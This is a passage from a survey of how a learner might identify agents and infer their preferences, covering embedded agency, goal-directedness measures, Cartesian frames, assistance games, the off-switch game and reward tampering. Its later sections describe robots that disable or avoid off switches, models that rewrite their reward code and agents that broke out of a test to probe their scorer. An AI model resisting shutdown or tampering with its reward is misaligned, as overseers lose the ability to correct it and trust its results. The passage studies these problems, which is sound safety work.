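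A learner that treats the prisoners as independent would misread the first prisoner's silence. If it assumes that the other prisoner stays silent half the time whatever the first does, then silence adds an average of 3 years to the first prisoner's sentence and takes 7 off the other's. The learner would conclude that the first prisoner gives the other's years at least 3/7 of the weight he gives his own. Sen's moral code would also explain his silence, so there are now three explanations, and they attribute very different preferences to him.

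The prediction also depends on how the prisoner uses his beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only the effects of its choice, so a prisoner with the same beliefs and preferences would confess. A learner's model of behaviour therefore has to include a decision theory.

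Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent regards itself as embedded. Meulemans and colleagues point out that for any embedded agent, one can construct an agent separate from its environment that behaves identically, because it is certain that it is in a particular environment. In the prisoner's case, this would be an environment in which his silence causes the other's silence. A learner can keep the standard separation of agent and environment if it attributes this odd belief to him. But an assistant that tried to correct the belief might persuade him to confess, and if the other prisoner reasons in the same way, both would get 5 years.

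Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually reach a state in which each one's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. The proof requires each agent to give the true universe some probability from the start. Each agent must also give every possible history a positive probability, which prevents the division of zero by zero in the five-and-ten problem. This second condition doesn't guarantee that the resulting values are sensible, as the agent that feared insanity shows.

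### When the separation is good enough

Separating agent and environment is still useful. Orseau and Ring call the separation "quite successful as a working hypothesis" and accept that their own model may be a step backward for narrow AI because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. Wyeth and Hutter argue that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to keep the two apart.

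Some researchers deliberately keep the boundary while accepting that it isn't real. A Cartesian world model divides everything into environment states, observations, the agent's internal states, and actions, so that one can ask which of these an agent cares about. The grandmother in Wentworth's example cares about the state of the environment, whereas an agent that cared only about its observations would be just as content with forged letters. The two may behave identically if neither knows that letters can be forged, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help them.

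For preference inference, separating the agent from its environment should be a good approximation if the agent affects what it cares about only through its recorded actions, and if nothing around it predicts or copies it. Its surroundings also shouldn't change how it makes decisions, and the task should be small enough for it to foresee the consequences that matter. The taxi drivers in Pittsburgh roughly met these conditions, since they knew the roads and their thinking had no effect on the traffic. Demski and Garrabrant expect the approximation to break down as AI systems become smarter. Such systems may be better at modifying themselves and at finding effects that their designers didn't list as actions.

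In an MDP, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the state and the action. An experimenter can test this directly by holding both fixed and varying how the agent reaches its decision, for example by making it calculate for longer or letting a predictor study its program first. If the results change, the agent is affecting the world through something other than its recorded actions. Another sign would be an agent that treats its copies differently from strangers when the payoffs are the same, although it might simply care more about its copies. Poor predictions in a new environment are weaker evidence, because an ambiguous reward or a wrong discount factor could also cause them.

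Some failures are easy to repair. Heating Up becomes an ordinary MDP if the learner adds the agent's temperature to the state and treats calculation as an action. An agent that would overheat then does best to take one prize, however many it wants. The card game is harder to repair because Alice's losses depend on what Bob knows about her policy. The learner would have to include her policy in the state, but then it could no longer compare how different policies would do in the same state.

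## Deciding which part of the world is the agent

So far, someone has always told the learner which part of the world is the agent. When the agent is part of its environment, there may be several reasonable choices. Suppose the walker who chooses between two exits now always follows the directions on his phone. Nine evenings in ten, the directions take him to the far exit, past a café that pays the app's maker for every passer-by. On the tenth, the café is closed, and they take him to the near exit.

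If the learner draws the boundary around the man, his inputs are directions and his outputs are steps. The learner infers that he prefers to follow directions and doesn't care which exit he uses. If it draws the boundary around the phone, the inputs are the café's opening hours and the outputs are directions, so the phone seems to prefer taking people past the café when it is open. If the boundary encloses both and the learner doesn't record the opening hours, the pair behaves like the walker before he had a phone, using the far exit nine times in ten. If the near exit is worth 0, the learner infers the same reward of 2.71 for the far exit as before, because that reward, discounted by 0.9², is worth about 2.20, or ln 9, at the office.

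If the phone breaks, a learner that studied the man alone would predict that he will look for other directions, such as signs, while one that studied the man and the phone together would predict that he will keep using the far exit. Both may have missed what he wants. He could want to get home quickly and simply believe that the phone gives the right directions.

### Preferences in a world of cells

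*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) proposes a way to infer preferences when nobody has identified the agents. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Its standard formal versions start with a list of agents and their utility functions, but a purely physical model of the world doesn't include such a list.

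Oesterheld's world consists of cells, each in one of finitely many states, and a rule determines the whole world's next state from its current one. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at a particular step. The walker would be a structure, and so would the walker with his phone, or his left shoe with a nearby lamp. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the world.

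To find out what an unfamiliar organism wants, one might put it in different environments and see what it brings about. But some results, such as an increase in entropy, happen with or without the organism. One could also invent a goal so specific that it fits whatever the organism does. Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to allow for both problems:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

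Here P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there at that step. P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before we see the structure, and it is higher for goals with simpler descriptions. P(structure) is the sum of P(structure | u) × P(u) over all utility functions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities P(u | structure) add up to 1.

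Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "u was the goal of whoever chose this structure", because the second describes a process that could have produced the data. Most structures were not chosen by anyone, and he accepts that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions", only the structure itself.

Suppose the world is a row of cells, each dry, wet or stone. Water spreads one cell to the right at each step but can't enter stone. One cell in the middle is either stone or dry. We consider two utility functions. The first is 1 if the last cell stays dry forever and 0 otherwise, and the second is always 0. The second is simpler, so we give it a prior probability of 0.8 and the first 0.2. Someone who wanted the last cell to stay dry would choose stone with probability 0.9, say, and someone who didn't care would choose it half the time.

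If the middle cell contains stone, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the goal of staying dry and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the constant function. The probability of the goal of staying dry is therefore 0.18/0.58, or 31 per cent. If the cell contains dry ground, that probability is 0.02/0.42, or about 5 per cent.

The evidence is stronger if few alternatives would have served the goal. Suppose 100 structures are possible and only this one keeps the water out. An indifferent chooser would have picked it one time in a hundred, so the probability rises to 96 per cent. If ten of the 100 work equally well and share the 0.9, it rises only to 69 per cent. A goal that nearly every structure serves, such as increasing entropy, gets almost no support.

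The result also depends on the priors, which Oesterheld calls "ultimately subjective". If we had given the two utility functions equal priors in the first version, the probability that the stone wants the last cell dry would have been 64 per cent instead of 31. He suggests weighting utility functions by the length of their shortest description, but that length still depends on the programming language.

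The other input, P(structure | u), requires a theory of rational choice. Evidential and causal decision theory can recommend different choices for the same goal, as they did for the prisoner in the previous section. They can therefore give the same structure different probabilities, which can lead to different inferred goals.

Oesterheld evaluates a history of the world by multiplying each utility by its probability and adding up the results for every structure at every step. A structure that serves no goal should get a high probability for constant utility functions, which don't affect comparisons between histories. But the probability of other goals is rarely zero. In the example, even the dry ground gets a small probability of preferring that the last cell stay dry. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total.

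Overlapping structures make this worse. If we add an irrelevant cell to the stone, both products shrink by the same factor, so the larger structure has the same inferred preferences as the stone, and the sum counts them again. For the same reason, the method doesn't have to choose between the man, the phone and the pair, but it may count the man's wish to get home many times. The full calculation is also impossible in practice, because it requires complete information about the world and sums that no computer can evaluate.

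### The intentional stance

Oesterheld's method reverses an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system. We can use the laws of physics (the physical stance), use what the system was built to do (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

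McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical version of this stance. They start with a system's complete policy, which specifies how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They then look for every pair of imagined environment and goal for which the policy is optimal, meaning that it gives the highest possible chance of achieving the goal at least once.

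Every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial. For a deterministic system, there is always one under which its policy is the only optimal one. This interpretation assigns the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible. A thermostat can be interpreted as trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, or as believing that a single wrong click would make success impossible. A stone can be interpreted as believing that it must stay still. These interpretations resemble the degenerate explanations of Armstrong and Mindermann, but here the learner can choose the beliefs as well as the goal.

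McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't yet identify the more useful interpretations. They also show that an optimal agent can act on what looks like a false belief. Suppose a woman needs to get one message through and is 90 per cent sure that her first attempt succeeded. She can send a second by one of two routes, one that works only if the first message arrived and one that works only if it didn't. She should use the second route, because another success would add nothing if the first message arrived. An observer might wrongly conclude that she thinks her first message was lost.

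### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. Their test takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns the probability that the system is an agent. A device is a rule for responding to inputs, while an agent pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. If both are equally likely beforehand,

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / (P(record | agent) + P(record | device))

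Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible agents or devices. The researchers tested this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it.

When the object went straight to a balloon, the agent models gave its moves a probability about 940 times as high as the device models did. When it ran in circles, the device models gave its moves a probability over 200 million times as high as the agent models did. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because no simple reactive rule would have got it there. In another test, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device if the agent models assumed a fixed goal and like an agent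 if they allowed the goal to change, so the classification depends on which goals the learner considers.

The thermostat, which Dennett called the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues point out that "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. If both predict the record equally well and start with equal weight, the thermostat has a 50 per cent chance of being an agent. The neural network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also only reacts to its current input, as the thermostat does, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

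The test assumes that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. The learner could run the test separately on the man, the phone and the pair, but the phone would be about as ambiguous as the thermostat, because "if the café is open, say far" is no more complicated than "take people past the open café". Measuring simplicity by program length also limits how strongly the test can favour an agent description. Any agent is also a device whose program consists of a planner and a goal, so the device description is longer by at most the length of the planner. The researchers suggest also counting the running time of device programs.

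### Changing what actions do

A record of what a system does can't show whether it would have acted differently in other circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

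To test this, an experimenter describes the situation with a set of variables and changes how they affect one another. For example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. When it tries to go left or right, it succeeds three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it goes left. It also goes left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice makes it slip three times in four.

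Next, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The procedure produces a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and assigns decisions and goals to agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents act optimally and learn about each change.

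A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent under this definition. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are fixed after training but would have been different if trained in a different environment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same definition of agency and calls it functional because it doesn't require consciousness.

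The man would stop following his phone if he learnt it was sending him in circles. The app's maker would change the directions if the café stopped paying. The test would therefore find two agents: the man, who wants to get home, and the phone together with its maker, who wants the payments. If the app were designed only to get him home, it would share his goal, and the procedure would label all the decisions as one agent's. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mistake they hope to correct.

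The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram shows the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, it labels the position as the goal. Likewise, a learner that recorded which exit the man used, but not when he got home, might conclude that he cared about the exit for its own sake.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of a verdict, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return a number. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming a given goal than by guessing. For a single decision between n actions, the goal-directedness of a policy towards a utility function u is

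max over β of the average of [ln P(action | state, u, β) − ln(1/n)]

The probability comes from the maximum-entropy model described earlier, in which the coefficient β sets how consistently the system pursues u. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms in brackets.

Suppose a room is too cold or too warm equally often, and a thermostat can turn the heating on or off. We take u to be 1 if it makes the right choice for comfort and 0 otherwise. If it always chooses correctly, the model can predict every decision with certainty, so the score is 0 − ln(1/2) = 0.69. If it is wrong one time in five, the best β predicts the right choice with a probability of 80 per cent, and the score is

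0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A thermostat stuck in the "on" position scores 0 for comfort. The scores of 0.69 and 0.19 match those MacDermott and colleagues calculate for a mouse that always goes towards its cheese and one that does so 80 per cent of the time. A thermostat that always made the room uncomfortable would also score 0.69, since β can be negative.

If the goal is unknown, the method takes the highest score over a set of candidate utility functions. In a test on a small grid, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to a row of squares and measured the optimal policies for each version. The score for the true reward fell because more policies now did well. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed high because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those squares counted. A learner that chose the goal with the highest score would therefore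 infer a narrower preference than the true one.

The method is also bad at separating means from ends. If a decision affects an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. This makes evidence easier to find, since an agent with a goal for next week will show signs of it tomorrow. But a learner would need something like the experiments with the ice and the cheese to find out which variable the agent ultimately cares about.

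Goal-directedness scores depend heavily on the chosen variables. Every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the candidate goals must exclude the system's own actions. If they also exclude what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness rather than as evidence that the system has no goals.

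### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, causes its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They claim that we can judge whether something has each property only relative to a frame, a set of prior commitments about what counts as having it.

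The boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in more than one place, as in Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether something causes its own actions depends on the variables in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Attributing a goal requires a rule for which goals are meaningful, because without one, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A working thermostat responds to the temperature but always follows the same rule, so it is adaptive only if a change in output counts as adapting.

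Some answers may still be better than others. Speed also depends on a frame, but two people who agree on one can measure the same speed. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by how well they help to predict or explain behaviour, but they leave this and a mathematical definition of frames to later work. Some differences between frames also have little effect. Whether we draw the man's boundary at his eyes or at his optic nerve hardly matters, since both carry nearly the same information about the corridor, but including his phone matters much more.

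In 2020, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed Cartesian frames as a mathematical way to describe the boundary between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that maps each combination of the two to the resulting world. The same set of possible worlds can have many frames, and the definition doesn't pick out one as correct.

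Suppose the phone can say "near" or "far" and the man can use the near or far exit, so there are four possible worlds. In the frame where the man is the agent, the environment is what the phone says. He has four options: always use the near exit, always use the far exit, do what the phone says, or do the opposite. An agent controls whether a fact is true if one of its options guarantees the fact and another prevents it, whatever the environment is. The man controls which exit he uses. An agent observes whether a fact is true if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first when the fact is true and the second when the fact is false. The man observes what the phone says.

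If the man and phone together are the agent, they can bring about any of the four worlds, so they control both the directions and the exit. Garrabrant proved that an agent can't both observe and control the same fact, provided there is at least one possible environment, so they observe neither. If the phone alone is the agent, it controls the directions. Whether it also controls the exit depends on which policies the man might have, and it does if he is certain to obey.

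Moving the boundary between agent and environment can turn something the agent knows into something it does, which matters because a learner treats actions as evidence of preferences. Cartesian frames make the choice of boundary explicit, but they don't determine which frame to use or what the agent in it wants.

### Agents as running programs

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, is a framework for identifying agents among the programs that the physical world runs. Its hypotheses describe the world without singling out anyone's observations, and they also describe what programs output. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to the use of sets of probability distributions. An agent that can't settle on a single distribution judges each plan by the distribution in its set under which that plan does worst.

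Roughly, the world is running a program if the world would have been different had the program's output been different. A calculator that shows 56 for 7 × 8 would have shown 54 if that had been the answer, so it is running the multiplication. A stone would look the same either way, so the theory gives us a principled reason not to interpret every stone as running every program.

An agent is then a running program that is unusually good at achieving some goal. In a proposal from 2022, Kosoy gives each possible utility function u a weight proportional to

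2^(−length(u)) / P(a random program would do at least as well by u)

Suppose the walker's goal of getting home quickly takes 20 bits to describe, and one random program in 2³⁰, or about a billion, would do as well as he does. This goal's weight is 2⁻²⁰ × 2³⁰ = 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The goal of taking exactly the steps he takes might need 50 bits. If about one random program in 2⁵⁰ takes the same steps, that goal's weight is about 1. The opposite goal, getting home slowly, has a tiny weight because nearly any program would do at least as well as he does.

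Like Oesterheld's formula, this one favours simple goals that few alternatives would have served equally well. It avoids the degenerate explanations in this example, but only by assuming that agents are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a learner needs some assumption of this kind.

Kosoy's proposal also addresses which agents an AI assistant should help. The assistant looks for its precursors, the agents whose choices could have prevented it from running, and then works out which of them are its users. If the man switched on the assistant, he is a precursor, but his phone is one only if it influenced his decision. The assistant still needs a way to tell users from other precursors, such as the engineers who built it.

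The theory is far from practical, because no computer can find the shortest description of every goal. The theory also can't represent a preference that some program not run. Someone who prefers no simulation of herself to one that suffers seems to have such a preference.

### Would a rainforest pass?

Trees in a rainforest release water vapour, some of which falls again as rain and helps the trees survive. Assuming that the forest wants to stay wet predicts this about as well as assuming that a thermostat wants to keep the room warm predicts what the thermostat does. If the forest passes a test for agents, one might conclude that the test is too permissive, or that a learner should take the forest's preferences into account.

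The tests would probably give different results for the forest. It passes the formal version of the intentional stance automatically, as everything does. Its score for goal-directedness could be high if the candidate goals included humidity. The causal test is harder to pass. If releasing water made the forest drier, the existing trees would mostly keep releasing it, as the thermostat does with the cooler. Over many generations, natural selection might favour trees that released less. But if humidity no longer affected how well trees reproduced, selection would stop responding to it. The test would therefore suggest that humidity is at most a means, and that reproduction is the goal of each species together with its evolution. It would not identify a goal for the forest as a whole.

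People pass the causal test easily, since they change their plans when told that their actions have different consequences. But this doesn't show that a learner can find everything it needs by studying them. A learner trying to find out what is good for a forest and its inhabitants would do better to examine a person's brain than her toe, but her aims also develop through what she encounters. If she will come to care about orchids only after living among them, even a perfect model of her present preferences may leave them out.

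The tests also don't determine whose preferences should count. Even given the same description of the forest's behaviour, Oesterheld's sum would include the forest's possible goals, each weighted by its probability, while Kosoy's assistant would ignore them unless the forest counted as one of its users.

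## Learning from people while acting in their world

An assistant that has identified its user usually has to start helping before it knows everything she wants. Most of the learners described so far only watch people or ask them questions. An assistant also moves things, spends money and gets in the way, and the user responds to what it does. Its actions therefore affect both her life and the evidence it gets about her preferences.

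### Two players with one reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

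In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever θ turns out to be. This avoids a mistake that a designer could make with ordinary IRL. If someone makes coffee every morning, IRL infers a reward function that favours getting coffee. A robot that adopted this function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would make coffee for the person.

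Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied assistants that must infer a person's hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person is a player, so she can take into account what the robot will learn from her.

### Why the person teaches and the robot asks

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot has a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

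Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips leads to 92θ, and making one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. This raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69.0 to 69.3, because her preference is usually strong enough for the robot to guess correctly without it.

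Teaching helped more clearly in a simulation in which a person steered a robot around a grid while the robot inferred which squares she valued. In an ordinary expert demonstration, she went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learnt little about the others. When teaching, she visited both areas of high reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested 500 random reward functions and found that the robot did significantly better on its own after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones.

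The robot has a similar reason to ask questions. If it had to make office supplies without any demonstration, its best choice would be 50 of each, worth 50. If it knew θ, it could pick the best of its three options and get 67.8 on average. So it should ask any question that reveals θ if asking lowers the reward by less than 17.8. Its designers don't need to program it to be curious, because asking increases the shared reward.

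Teaching violates the usual assumption in IRL that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. If someone walks to a cupboard to show a robot where the spare coffee is, the robot could conclude from ordinary IRL that she likes visiting the cupboard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games in which the person teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and found that she received more reward as a result. A robot can also make the opposite mistake and interpret an aimless walk past the cupboard as a lesson.

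### Solving larger games

Finding the best pair of policies is difficult because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by imagining a coordinator who gives both players instructions but doesn't know θ. The coordinator tells the person what to do for each possible θ, so with 3 actions and 10 possible values of θ there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sets of instructions at every step. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Their method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational.

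Exact solutions are still rarely practical. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a fast exact method for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies players who meet repeatedly and learn their policies as they go. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best pair of policies in hindsight. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe to be true.

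Researchers had long tested assistance games only on toy problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks. Each correct change earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

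A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, produced assistants that hardly helped. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting, using a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and a search algorithm to plan from these predictions. In tests with a simulated person, the pair completed 80 per cent of the house on average, compared with 71 per cent when the simulated person worked alone. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the simulated person's building actions fell from 200 to 158.

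This worked only if the simulated person resembled a real one. After five minutes, real people had built 42 per cent of a house, while a model close to Boltzmann rationality had built 96 per cent. Assistants trained with such near-rational models did worst when paired with other simulated people. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

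Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build a house with different assistants and rate how helpful each was on a scale of 1 to 5. AssistanceZero scored 3.1 on average, a human expert 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. When someone broke a block because a wall was too tall, AssistanceZero would remove the others at that height. The study didn't include an assistant trained by RLHF, which the researchers thought would be hard to apply because a single move left or up is difficult to judge on its own.

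They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They point out that this could be dangerous because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. With a shared reward, it has no such incentive.

### The off switch

A shared reward can also give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action has a utility of U for the person, and only she knows U. Switching off has a utility of 0.

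Suppose the robot thinks U is 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when U is 4, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This is more than 0.4 as long as e is below about 0.45, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong four times in ten. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.2, because her decision would carry no more information about U than a lightning strike that disabled the robot. The robot has a reason to wait only if it treats her choice as evidence about U.

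Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. But a robot that is certain U is 4 gains nothing by waiting and loses 4e. This can be the right result. For example, a self-driving car that is certain it should take a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

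If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × (average slope of her probability of allowing the action) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

The slope measures how much more likely she is to allow the action as U increases. The first term is therefore large when the robot is uncertain and her choices depend strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

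Later work relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered people with limited rationality who send the system messages about their preferences. They again found that a system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

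If a designer tried to make a robot safer by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, the robot would be worse at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this effect was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The robot may also have other ways to learn U, so it could disable the switch, learn U and then decide. In the example, waiting for a person who is wrong one time in ten is worth 1.96, while learning U perfectly from another source is worth 2.4 minus the utility lost in learning it. The robot would therefore disable the switch instead of waiting for her if that loss was below 0.44.

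Even a faultless person may not know everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. Suppose half of all software updates are harmless and worth 4 to a user. The other half are worth 4 on ordinary days but −5 when she has a deadline, which is every second day. Only the assistant knows which updates are harmless, and only the user knows when she has a deadline. If the assistant always asks without explaining, she will refuse every update on deadline days, because the average of 4 and −5 is negative, and the average result will be 2. If the assistant installs harmless updates without asking and asks about the rest, the average rises to 3. This is the best policy for her, but she can't easily tell an assistant that follows it from one that has misjudged which updates are harmless.

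### When the robot's model is wrong

These calculations depend on the robot's beliefs. Suppose the chance that U is −5 is really 40 per cent, but the robot thinks it is only 2 per cent. It then values acting at 3.82 and waiting at 3.92 − 4.02e, so it will act without waiting if it thinks she is wrong more than about 2.5 per cent of the time. But acting is really worth only 0.4 on average. The robot would make a similar mistake if it was right about U but badly overestimated how often she is wrong.

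*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses the orders to infer what a person wants. If the second robot's model is correct and it acts optimally on what it infers, it does at least as well as the first on average, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that match its estimate of what is best for the person.

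A robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders can go wrong if its model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the robot can clean a room slowly and badly, at medium speed and quality, or quickly and well. She orders the medium option because the fast one is noisy, but the robot's model includes only speed and quality. Depending on the weights she gives them, either the fast option or the slow one is best, or all three are equal. No weights make the medium option the single best, so the robot will treat her order as a mistake however often she repeats it.

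Milli and colleagues found that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model of a person's preferences is missing relevant features, and more obedient when the model includes irrelevant ones. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also suggest checking how the robot would respond to the person's first order. A robot that infers the preferences under which the person's orders are most probable should nearly always follow that order. If it often wouldn't, its model probably lacks something, and it should go back to obeying.

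Programming errors can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This robot values shutting down at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more, whatever it learns about θ, so it ignores an order to shut down. If θ is 1, the faulty robot's action loses the person 50. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and reduces her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, no strategy makes the robot worth using.

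If the designers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can order the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one, which gives her an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the off switch if it can, because it expects to lose reward if she shuts it down. The designers could give it exactly the reward it would otherwise expect when it shuts down. Carey shows that this makes the robot indifferent only once it has reached the switch. Before that, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as being able to use its parts for something else, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

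The theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still holds, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's utility are correct. Carey argues that an off switch is most useful when such assumptions have failed. To rely on uncertainty alone, designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation.

### When the evidence is within reach

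Many AI systems learn from a reward signal that some physical device produces. Suppose people press a button whenever they like what a robot is doing. If the robot's goal is to maximise button presses, its best plan may be to seize the button. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading. Locking the button away helps only until the robot finds a way to reach it, and its goal gives it a reason to keep looking.

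In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. The models had never been trained to rewrite the code that calculated their reward, but they did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents that had broken out of a test in July seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their scorer worked.

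In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an alternative called an observation-utility maximiser. It applies a utility function to the whole history of observations and actions that it expects from each plan. If the function scores histories by how clean the rooms are, a history in which the robot grabs the button and presses it a thousand times gets a low score. The robot can predict that pressing the button would produce a high signal, but it doesn't use that signal to choose a plan.

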